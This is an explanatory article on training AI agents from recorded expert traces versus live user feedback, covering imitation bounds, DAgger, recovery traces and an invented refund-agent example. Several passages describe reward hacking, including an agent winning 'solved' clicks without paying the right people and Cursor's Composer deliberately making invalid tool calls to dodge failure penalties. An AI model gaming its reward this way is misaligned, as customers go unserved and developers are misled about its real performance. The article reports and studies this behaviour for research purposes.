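# Training AI agents on recorded traces or on live user outcomes

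## What separates learning from recorded traces from learning from live users?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and reading the results before taking the next step. Developers can train one by imitation, adjusting it until it reproduces the actions in recorded examples of good work by a human expert or another model. They can also train it by live learning, which means letting real users work with the agent and updating it based on what those users do and how their tasks turn out. Imitation is still the usual method for language agents, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

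Recorded traces are fixed, so developers can read them, throw out the bad ones and train on the rest before anyone uses the agent. But the traces cover only the situations that somebody happened to record, and an agent in use will meet others, a difference called distribution shift. Live users supply the missing situations, along with evidence about the agent's work that is noisy, often late, open to manipulation and mixed with users' private information.

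### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests by chat. Each conversation takes 20 steps, such as looking up the order, asking for a photo, checking whether the parcel came back, and paying or refusing the refund. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a week and resolves 7,000 of them, or 70%, leaving 3,000 unresolved.

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In practice, it consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its settings, such as its written instructions. When a customer writes that a vase arrived broken, the policy might give an 80% probability to asking for a photo, 15% to paying the customer at once and 5% to calling a colleague. An action's propensity is the probability that the deployed version had of choosing it, so if the agent pays at once, the propensity of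 that action is 15%. A trace is the record of the whole attempt: the request, each action, each observation and how it ended.

"Resolved" in the 70% refers to the true outcome: either the right sum reached a customer who was owed it, or a customer who was owed nothing got a correct refusal, regardless of what anyone said or clicked. The shop can't tell this from the chat, so for training it needs a reward signal, a number that stands for the true outcome. It might choose 1 if the customer presses a "solved" button and 0 otherwise. Some customers will press the button when they read that their money is on its way, and then the payment will fail. This is a false accept, a failed attempt that is rewarded as a success. Zhang and colleagues describe the same gap on the web, where a form can appear to go through while the agent gets no indication of whether it filled in each field correctly. Reward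 hacking is when the agent learns behavior that raises the signal without improving the true outcome, such as promising refunds more warmly and getting more clicks without paying more of the right people.

### What the agent learns from, and who produced the data

Choosing between imitation and reinforcement learning is separate from choosing between recorded and live data, though people often treat them as one choice. An agent can learn from an expert's actions or from a reward, and in either case the data can come from someone else or from the agent itself. Data is on-policy if the version being trained generated it, and off-policy if it came from an expert or any other version.

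| | Someone else produced the data | The agent produced the data |
|---|---|---|
| **It learns from an expert's actions** | Behaviour cloning | An expert's corrections of the agent's own attempts |
| **It learns from a reward** | Offline reinforcement learning | Practice in a test environment; live learning |

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, would train the refund agent to do what the shop's best human clerks did in their recorded chats. Offline reinforcement learning would use a fixed set of old chats, good and bad, each with its reward, to work out which actions tend to lead to higher rewards. In a test environment, the agent would serve made-up customers using a copy of the order system and receive a reward for each run. In live learning, the agent would handle real money and learn from the reactions of real customers.

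The mathematics shows why the author of the data matters. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy π to minimise

−Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over all recorded pairs of a situation sᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ, so the penalty is large wherever the model gave the expert's choice a low probability. Nothing in the sum depends on what happened next. Reinforcement learning maximises something else, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

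J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)],

the average total reward over traces that π itself produces, where γ is a discount on later rewards. For the refund agent, with one reward at the end and no discount, J is simply the share of conversations that end in a click on "solved". The true outcome appears nowhere in the formula. And because the average runs over the agent's own traces, every change to the policy also changes which traces would count as fresh evidence. Offline methods have to estimate J from traces that some other policy left behind. Levine and colleagues think the effort worthwhile because live trial and error is expensive in robotics or education and dangerous in driving or healthcare.

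The two kinds of lesson also give the agent different amounts of information. A clerk's trace gives a target at each of 20 steps, while a click gives one number for all 20 and doesn't show which step went wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, compares reward-only learning to playing chess without a coach, and imitation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. It tests a remedy that belongs in the table's top right cell, in which the student model makes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model scores every token (roughly, every word). On a mathematics benchmark, this raised a small model's score from 60% to 70%, using between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that the company estimated more imitation would need to reach the same score.

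Some training methods don't fit these categories. Zhang and colleagues had agents try their own alternative actions in eight environments, then trained them on the results, such as an error message after an invalid date, without using a reward. These agents did better than agents trained only by imitation.

Practice and live learning fall in the same cell, so the two axes don't distinguish them. They differ in where the situations and the verdict come from. Coding has unusually good practice environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the hardest part to reproduce is the person directing the work. That is their main reason for training Composer, the agent in Cursor's code editor, on real use.

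### Learning in batches

Most live learning happens in cycles rather than in the middle of a conversation. Developers serve a version of the agent, collect data on what happens, compute an update, and serve the result. Jackson and colleagues write that one cycle at Cursor takes about five hours. The team gathers billions of tokens of use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version, and deploys it if it has not got noticeably worse. The version now serving users is the baseline, the updated one is the candidate, and the staged release of a candidate to users is its rollout. A careful team also sets a halting criterion in advance, which is a condition under which updates from a signal stop.

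Developers training on live users collect new data quickly because once the weights change, earlier traces are off-policy, meaning they came from a different version of the model. Cursor reports that for Tab, its code-completion model, it takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

An agent can learn without any change to its weights. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count adaptation by any means as learning, including through the text in the model's context. The shop could store a note that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, or it could rewrite the agent's instructions. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, combine written notes with weight updates. Their model writes notes on the lessons from its own traces, trains until it behaves as if the notes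 were present, and then collects more traces. The method needs no numerical reward, which suits real use because users mostly give feedback as text. So far the evidence comes only from two small text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, and not from real users.

The choice matters most when a lesson turns out to be wrong. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The essay excludes stored memory from its concerns for that reason. This seems to understate the risk of stored notes, since a bad note about couriers changes what the refund agent does from the next conversation on, even if the weights haven't changed since testing.

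### The argument for experience

Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argue that a model that copies people can become competent at what people do, but probably can't get far beyond them on many important tasks. Records of human work don't contain new theorems or better procedures that people haven't found yet. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It began with around a hundred thousand proofs that people had written over many years, generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

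They want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. They call an expert's score "human prejudgement" if it is given before anyone has seen those consequences, and an agent trained on such scores can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. People can still provide grounded rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Finally, they argue that the world changes, so a fixed system gradually stops fitting it.

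AlphaProof is strong evidence for letting a system learn from its own attempts, but almost none for learning from live users, because it had an exact checker and no customers. Feedback from live users can also be a prejudgement. A customer who presses "solved" as the chat closes is judging the result before receiving the money. A bank's confirmation five days later would be a grounded signal. Silver and Sutton list "likes" among the world's grounded signals, alongside exam results and error rates, but these are surely not equally close to what anyone wants.

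Better evidence for learning from live users comes from older kinds of system. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue against "train-then-fix", their term for freezing a system at release and retraining it when it decays. They point to Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that kept learning from the results. Lyft credited the algorithm with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. However, Lyft could see whether a ride took place, and its algorithm had far less freedom than an agent that writes to customers. Behdin and colleagues limit their thesis to deployments with a reward signal that can be trusted. They include click-through and acceptance rates among such signals, and for agents, much of the argument depends on whether those rates are trustworthy.

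### The argument for a fixed version

The Oxford essay describes the usual sequence for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that users meet the same model that testers examined, so the test report stays valid until the next update. If the weights keep changing in use, the report describes a model that no longer exists. In one of the essay's scenarios, this causes harm without an attacker. Users, most of them honest, push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, and because the assistant learns from satisfied users, it gradually refuses less. The refund agent could change in the same way. Most customers who protest have a fair claim, so giving in earns clicks, and after some months the agent also gives in to fraudsters who protest. This is a thought experiment, not a measurement. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model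 gains (2026)*, users who deliberately feed in bad data and updates that accidentally undo safety training can lead to the same result.

A system that learns from live users also needs repeated testing. *In-Cell Learning (2026)* describes loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, because benchmark reports, reviews by people who attack the system to find faults, and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights. The slides of the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), from a conference on agents that keep learning, add that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually.

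Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed system isn't safe either, because it decays or depends on people to repair it. They also grant that periodic retraining is a form of learning. Much of the disagreement is then about how often a system changes, who decides, and which tests come between changes. Batches help because a candidate doesn't change while someone tests it, but a five-hour cycle leaves time only for automatic tests. Safety properties that take people days to check will go unchecked from one version to the next, and for those properties the case for a fixed version looks strong.

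### What makes live signals hard to learn from

Noise is the least serious problem, at least for a company with enough users. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh, on-policy data, training needs large batches before progress shows. The shop with the refund agent is too small to match Cursor's pace, because the agent would see only about 300 conversations in five hours. At a true resolution rate of 70%, the measured rate would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Over a full week, that falls to about half a point.

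Distribution shift persists with live data. Returns in January differ from returns in June, and the agent causes some of the change itself. If it starts paying refunds without a photo, people hear about it and different people write in. Lyft had a milder form of this problem, since every match moved a driver and so affected the next match.

Learning from live users also raises privacy concerns. A refund trace can contain a name, an address, a photo of someone's kitchen or a medical reason for returning a product. A clerk who records example conversations for training knows how they will be used, but a customer who came for a refund may not. If that customer later asks the shop to erase the conversation, the shop can delete the trace but not what the model has already learned from it.

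Unreliable signals are worse than noisy ones because their errors lean in one direction, so a larger batch only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Cursor's training process at first discarded conversations in which its agent, Composer, had made an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose that in the shop all 7,000 well-served customers press "solved" each week, and so do 600 of the 3,000 whose cases went wrong, for a measured success rate of 76%. An update that gets 400 more of the badly served customers to press "solved" would raise the measured rate to 80%, while the true success rate would remain 70%.

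## Why do agents that copy recorded traces fail on long tasks?

An agent trained on recorded traces copies what good clerks did, so the shop avoids those misleading clicks and no customer has to rate anything. But one wrong step can put the agent in a situation no clerk has faced, where it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake. Longer tasks give it more chances to make that first mistake.

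### How small errors add up

Behaviour cloning minimises −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), a sum over only the situations that the expert reached. When the agent is in use, its own earlier actions determine which situations it meets, so its error rate on the traces can be a poor predictor of its error rate in use.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert reaches, and each step costs between 0 (done right) and 1 (wasted). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

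C(π) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε,

where C is the average total cost of a task, T is the number of steps in it and π* is the expert's policy.

Until its first error, the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations that the expert reaches, and ε is still its error rate. The chances of an error add up to Tε over the whole task, so the chance that the agent has gone wrong by any given step is at most Tε. In the worst case, every step after the first error is wasted and adds a loss of 1. Each of the T steps then has an expected extra loss of at most Tε, so the total is at most T²ε.

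For the refund agent, take ε = 0.01 and T = 20. The chance that the first error comes at step t is 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹. If the agent can't recover from any error, an error at step t wastes that step and all later ones, 21 − t in all. The average loss is

Σₜ (21 − t) × 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ ≈ 2.0 steps out of 20.

The general bound gives 4 lost steps, because it allows for errors that all come early. The losses are also uneven. About 82% of conversations contain no error, and the other 18% lose nearly 11 steps each. Doubling the length to 40 steps would more than triple the average loss, to 7.2 steps.

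If each error affects only the step on which it happens, the loss is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 steps. Ross and colleagues prove a general version, in which the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. But here ε has to be the error rate in the situations the agent reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. A shop that measures a 1% error rate on its clerks' traces hasn't measured that rate. Even if staff can reverse a wrong refund, the shop can't count on losing only 0.2 steps, because the agent would also have to act well after making one, and it can't learn that from clean traces.

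### A bound without the horizon

The T² result counted against behaviour cloning for years, and it motivated methods such as DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, came to a much kinder conclusion. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the objective given above. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the clone's average total reward J falls short of the expert's by at most

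8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the range of the total payoff, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose among, and n is the number of recorded traces. The length of the task doesn't appear.

The log probabilities of the 20 steps in a trace add up to the log probability of the whole trace, so training fits whole traces. As n grows, the chance that a conversation contains any departure from the expert shrinks. That chance is the same whether the expert or the clone handles the conversation, because both stay in the same situations until they first disagree. The clone can lose at most R in a conversation with a departure, however early the departure comes.

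The bound is independent of the task length T only if three conditions hold. First, the total payoff, R, has to stay within a fixed range as tasks get longer. The refund agent meets this condition if it earns a single reward of 1 at the end. If the shop awarded a point for every correct step, R would be 20, and the bound would grow in proportion to T. Second, the complexity of the policy class, log|Π|, has to stay fixed as T grows. It can stay fixed when the policy uses the same weights at every step, as a language model does. If each step has a separate policy, log|Π| grows with T, and if each step also has its own payoff, the bound again grows with T². Third, the policy class has to contain the expert's own policy.

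Foster and colleagues tested agents trained to copy recorded traces on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, with tasks of 50 to 500 steps. The agents did no worse on the longer tasks. However, a small language model trained to close brackets in the right order did get worse as the strings grew. They suggest that longer strings need a more complex expert, so the set of policies the learner could choose from had to grow, even though the weights were shared across steps.

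The two results are consistent because they hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step. At 1%, the share of conversations with an error rises from 18% at 20 steps to 33% at 40. Foster and colleagues fix the number of traces, and their guarantee on the share of flawed conversations is no worse at 40 steps than at 20. If errors were independent, keeping the share at 18% over 40 steps would require an error rate of about 0.5% per step. This lower rate is possible because a longer trace contains more decisions to learn from.

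The bound describes how difficulty grows with task length under its conditions, but it is no use for deciding how many traces to record. If every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, the bound guarantees nothing until there are about 700 billion traces.

Being able to ask an expert during training does not solve the problem in the worst case. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, let a learner attempt N tasks and ask the expert for the right action in every situation it reached. Its worst-case shortfall is still of order |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations, and behaviour cloning from N recorded traces achieves the same order. Neither learner knows anything about situations it never saw, and one can construct tasks in which those situations are ruinous. The T² reappears because this setting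 has a payoff at every step and a separate action to learn for each situation at each step, which violates both conditions that keep the loss from growing with task length. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example after a single trace. The example therefore proves how much a clone with error rate ε can lose, but not that cloning must produce such an error rate.

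The worst-case claim need not hold for every task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a simple second action repairs any mistake in the first. A learner that can ask the expert learns the repair quickly, while one that only copies traces needs a huge number of them to learn the first action. For example, clerks might open a chat in a hundred different ways, but asking for the order number works after all of them.

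### Which assumptions a language-model agent breaks

| Assumption behind the horizon-free bound | Does it hold for a language-model agent? |
|---|---|
| Total payoff stays in a fixed range | Yes, with one verdict at the end |
| Longer tasks need no more complex policy | Doubtful, despite shared weights |
| The model can represent the expert | Often not |
| The expert always acts the same way | Not if several clerks made the traces |
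| The traces are a fair sample of the expert's work | Not after developers filter them |
| The agent works in the environment that the traces came from | Not once users change |

When a model can't match the expert exactly, its error can again grow with the length of the task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mismatch to limited capacity, a strong teacher paired with a weaker student, or information that only the expert has. The paper shows that log-loss training can then settle on a model whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to the length of the output, even when a much closer model was available. No objective that adds up a loss for each step avoids this, including those used by methods that query the expert. A different estimator avoids the problem in theory but is impractical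 to compute. For a language model, the relevant length is in tokens, so a 20-step conversation with 200 tokens per step involves 4,000 predictions. These are again worst-case results, and the error may be much smaller in an ordinary refund chat.

Variation among experts does less damage. When an expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, Foster and colleagues' bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of traces. Halving the bound then takes four times as many traces instead of twice as many.

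### Success-only filtering removes the repairs

Developers usually keep the traces that ended well and discard the rest. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven existing training sets for computer-use agents, which work through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Four of the sets contain only perfect traces, and most errors in the other three are slips such as invalid clicks. In 619 failed attempts by six agents, however, mistakes in planning and perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year, caused 57.3% of the failures. Most errors surfaced at least three steps after they happened, with a median delay of 17 steps.

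An agent can therefore be good at completing tasks but bad at repairing its own mistakes. Kimi-K3, a strong open-weight model, solved 66.9% of the tasks in MyPCBench, a desktop benchmark, when it started from scratch, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed attempts. That comparison doesn't identify the cause, since Kimi-K3's training data may have had other weaknesses.

Hu and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training on traces that show recovery from errors. They took failed attempts, located the step that had caused each failure, and had a model continue from some point after it, with hints about what had gone wrong. They kept the continuations that completed the task and deleted the hints. After training on about 8,600 of these traces, a smaller model detected 35.2% of the errors in held-out tests, up from 19.9%. It still missed nearly two thirds, but the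 improvement is good evidence that imitation can teach recovery when the traces contain it.

Shortening traces can also remove repairs, because repairs tend to come late. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on stretches of different lengths. In one task, a software build has to fail before the agent can fix it. The agent trained on the shortest stretches completed this task in 2 of 8 attempts, compared with 7 of 8 for the agent trained on stretches four times as long. Eight attempts is a small sample, and a second task showed a smaller rise, from 2 to 4.

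The filter can also make a bad habit look safe in the traces it keeps. Suppose one clerk often pays without asking for a photo. Her chats with honest customers end correctly and stay in the set, while her chats with fraudsters end badly and are removed, so every remaining example of paying without a photo ends correctly. *GeoDisaster* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse disaster maps, describes a related problem in which a successful trace contains a broken rule that later steps made up for, and a clone learns to break the rule. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the mechanism follows directly from the training objective, which rewards the clone for matching every recorded action.

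So developers need traces that contain mistakes, but the agent must not learn to copy them. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work in a command-line terminal. A weaker model fails at a task, and a stronger one takes over from the resulting state, knowing only that the attempt failed. The training input includes the failed actions, but the sum of log-probabilities covers only the stronger model's repair, so the agent learns what to do after a mistake without being trained to repeat it. However, the input also contains a short prompt to recover, so these examples teach an agent to repair mistakes more directly than they teach it to notice them.

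Failed traces can also be relabelled. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives a failed attempt a new goal that it did achieve, so a chat in which the agent was supposed to pay a refund but arranged an exchange becomes an example of how to arrange an exchange. Across four model families, this beat training on successes alone by 7.6% to 11.4%. Relabelling makes use of data that would otherwise be wasted, but it does little to teach agents to recover from mistakes, because the relabelled trace looks like a clean success.

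### Experts act on what the trace leaves out

Suppose the clerks pay at once in 15% of broken-vase chats, always because a colleague has told them that the warehouse dropped a pallet. The chats don't mention the pallet, so the clone can't distinguish them from chats in which the clerk asked for a photo. The policy that minimises the training loss therefore pays at once in a random 15% of broken-vase chats. A million more traces would only make the clone's estimate of that rate more precise.

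Robotics researchers call this an imitation gap. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, cites a proof that the gap leads to poor policies. The evidence for language models is mixed. The review reports 2026 experiments in which giving the teacher extra information harmed students that reason at length before answering, while the same information helped students trained simply to follow instructions. The effect also depended on how much information the teacher had. These experiments used live teachers, so they are only indirect evidence about recorded traces.

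Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, so traces from those models can be missing the reasons for each action. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) works with traces of this kind, which show the model's tool calls but not its reasoning. A model trained on these traces can learn to look up a customer by email without learning why the lookup was necessary.

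The remedy for missing repairs can create this gap too. Hu and colleagues' demonstrator gets hints about the error that the student doesn't get. If the demonstrator checks the order history and finds the mistake before fixing it, the student can learn to check. But a demonstrator that fixes the entry without checking teaches the student to make corrections it has no grounds for. Curators should probably discard recovery traces in which the fix comes before any evidence for it.

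### Users change after the recording

All the guarantees above depend on the agent working in the environment the traces came from. For the shop, that means the same mix of requests and customer reactions. This condition may fail on the first day, since people may write differently to a bot than to a clerk, and it becomes less likely to hold over time.

A small change in conditions can cause errors in many more long conversations. Suppose the shop starts delivering to parcel lockers after the recordings end. Lockers come up in 10% of conversations, and in those the agent errs at 10% of steps instead of 1%. About 88% of the locker conversations will then contain an error, which raises the overall share from 18% to 25%. More recordings from before the change would improve the agent's performance under the old conditions, but they wouldn't show it how to handle lockers.

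There is less evidence for this gap than for the other two. The 2026 recovery experiments can't measure it because they test agents on benchmarks in which users don't change. Xie and colleagues address a related problem: recordings of failures go out of date when the agent itself changes. The agent makes different mistakes after further training, so they keep collecting new failures and use the most recent first. This is easy in a terminal, where the team can rerun a task at any time, but the shop has to wait for new customers before it can record how they behave.

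### What imitation still does well

An agent that imitates an expert doesn't have to find good actions by trial and error. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that expert examples make learning faster and more focused, and that a model that learns the patterns in an expert's work can handle some situations it hasn't seen.

Training on recovery traces can produce large gains even on tasks that start cleanly. Hu and colleagues trained their model on these traces without reinforcement learning, which raised the share of MyPCBench tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts from 9.2% to 24.5%. They built the training tasks from MyPCBench tasks, so the model's rise from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a different benchmark, is better evidence of general improvement.

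Imitation is also a common first stage before learning from rewards, because an agent that almost never succeeds earns too few rewards to learn much. Xie and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 recovery traces and then with reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, from 20.2% to 34.8%.

Developers can also check a clone with little effort before release. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, the clone's log loss on expert traces held back from training closely tracked its actual reward. A shop could compare two versions of its agent by their log loss on last month's chats, without testing either on customers, as long as this month's customers want much the same things.

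## How much can practice in test environments repair before users are involved?

A clone goes wrong mainly when its own mistakes lead to situations that its recorded traces don't cover. In a test environment, such as a copy of the shop's order system with made-up customers, the agent can make those mistakes without hurting anyone. An expert can then show the agent what to do next, or the agent can learn from how the environment responds.

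### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the classic way to use an expert during practice. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. The expert does the task, and developers train a first student on the traces.
2. The student attempts the task. In every situation it reaches, the expert writes down the right action, but the student's own action takes effect.
3. Developers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data.
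4. They train a new student on the whole pool and return to step 2.

At the end, they keep the student that does best in validation tests.

Suppose the student misreads a delivery date and refuses a valid refund, and the simulated customer protests. The shop's best clerks never misread the date, so their traces contain no such protest. Under DAgger, a clerk labels this situation with the right response, "apologise and check the date again", which gives the next student an example to copy. Very weak students may reach situations that no later student will, so the clerk can also take over some steps in early rounds.

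The guarantee for the best student in the series is

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + uTε + O(1),

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and C, T and π* also keep their meanings. Here ε is the lowest average error rate that any single policy could have achieved across all the situations the students reached. The last term doesn't grow with T. The loss therefore grows in proportion to T, where behaviour cloning's worst case grows with T².

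The proof treats each round as a new prediction problem because each student reaches different situations. Over many rounds, retraining on the whole pool brings the average error close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one student must therefore have an error rate near ε in the situations it reached itself.

The linear bound is only useful if mistakes are recoverable. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01 again, if the expert can always repair a mistake within two steps, u is 2 and the main term is 2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.4 lost steps. If a single mistake can ruin the conversation, u is 20 and the term is 4 steps, the same as the bound for cloning. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds of the customer's time, but money paid to a fraudster may never be recovered. Practice in a test environment makes that payment harmless during training, but it is still irreversible when the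 agent serves real users.

DAgger also requires an expert to label every step, so a thousand practice conversations of 20 steps each need 20,000 labels per round. That is a lot of work for clerks, but a stronger language model can do it much more cheaply.

### Language models as teachers

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to coding agents. The students were two small open Qwen3 models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The students practised on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each repair. At every turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, with the teacher chosen less often in later rounds. The teacher labelled every turn, regardless of which model acted. In a variant, the student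 acted alone up to a random turn and the teacher finished the task.

The table shows the share of problems that each student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. Li and colleagues used 466 of its 500 problems because the other 34 failed to build on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
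| Imitation of successful teacher traces | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, teacher finishes the task | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn DAgger beat the strongest alternative, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points (18 problems) with the smaller student model and 3.6 points (17 problems) with the larger. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither lead is conclusive by itself, although DAgger also scored highest with both students on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks. The comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because GRPO, which scores several runs at the same task against one another, was trained on only 293 tasks.

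More direct evidence that DAgger reduced distribution shift comes from Li and colleagues, who measured how far the 4B student's policy differed from the teacher's in situations the student reached. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different. Under imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

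Much of what the teacher taught was basic, such as submitting a repair at all. The untrained 4B model did so for only 52.1% of the problems, and imitation alone raised this to 97.6%. DAgger hardly changed that figure, so its advantage came from better repairs. For example, 15.9% of the failed repairs submitted under DAgger had syntax or runtime errors, compared with 20.3% under imitation.

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, but the teacher grades the student's action instead of naming a better one. For each token the student generates, the training signal is

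log π_teacher(a | s) − log π_student(a | s).

Suppose the student gives a 50% probability to paying for a broken vase at once and the teacher gives it 5%. If the student pays, the signal is log(0.05/0.50) ≈ −2.3, which pushes that probability down. Suppose also that the student gives a 40% probability to asking for a photo and the teacher gives it 80%. If the student asks, the signal is about +0.7, which pushes that probability up. The average signal over the student's own actions is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher, so raising it brings the two policies closer together.

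Distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed commercial models don't provide, while DAgger needs only the teacher's text. Distillation also starts slowly when the student is weak, because the teacher grades attempts that have already failed. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled 4B student solved 13% of a 100-problem subset, compared with 20% for the DAgger student.

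### Handing over part-way through a run

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far student models that had already learned to imitate an expert drifted from it during long tasks. They used ten coding tasks, with 50 runs per model. At every turn, they converted the history of each run into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly.

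One remedy is to let the student start each run and switch to the expert at a random turn, up to the thirtieth. The expert sees the history but isn't told that another model produced it. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, repaired it and tested the repair. Developers keep the run if the final repair passes the tests, and train the student only on the expert's turns. DAgger's single-step labels can't be checked this way, because no test can score one action in the middle of a repair. However, the method loses DAgger's guarantee.

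These on-policy expert corrections raised scores over ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student gained 4.6 percentage points, or 23 more problems solved out of 500, with about the same number of training traces. Mixing corrections with complete expert traces worked better than using either alone, and the best mixture reached 40.0%.

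Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own successful runs, without an expert. This barely helped the smaller student and made the larger one much worse. Even when the expert finished the run, including the student's turns in the training loss lowered the larger student's score to 31.8%, compared with 40% when those turns were left out. That was barely above its score of 31.2% before training.

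Some successful runs were bad examples. A student might read files for 20 turns, or repeat the same command three times, and still solve an easy problem. Such runs made up only 8.5% of the smaller student's data and 3.6% of the larger one's. But on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar problems, the smaller student's score fell from 13.3% before training to 11% when these runs were included, and rose to 17% when they were removed. The refund agent could learn a similar habit from a chat in which it asked for the order number four times before refunding the right amount.

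### Early experience

An agent can also learn from practice without an expert available. In Zhang and colleagues' early experience method, the agent tries several alternatives to the expert's action in each situation in a recorded trace. There are two ways to train on the results.

In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the next situation s′, as returned by the environment, from the current situation s and the action a. The loss is −Σ log p(s′ | s, a). The refund agent would learn, for instance, that the order system rejects a payment when the parcel hasn't been scanned in. The model is then trained by ordinary imitation.

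In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. In a shopping example, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model's alternative is a $30 red one. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget, and this lesson applies to other products.

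Both methods beat imitation with all three models tested, but the gains varied widely between benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, world modelling raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a travel-planning test, self-reflection raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 17.2% to 32.2%. On WebArena-Lite, which uses realistic websites, the same model's rate rose from 4.9% to 8.5%. Early experience with an eighth of the expert traces on WebShop also beat imitation with all of them.

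One comparison suggests that the observed results of alternative actions matter more than the extra text. Zhang and colleagues had a model explain the expert's actions without trying any alternatives. Training on those explanations lowered the WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%.

The method repairs less than DAgger in one respect. Each alternative branches off from the expert's path, so the agent sees what follows one wrong step but not where it would be ten steps later. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier situation so the agent can try something else. Zhang and colleagues note that most real-world agent environments lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset. The shop would have to build both before the agent could practise.

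### Does practice erase old skills?

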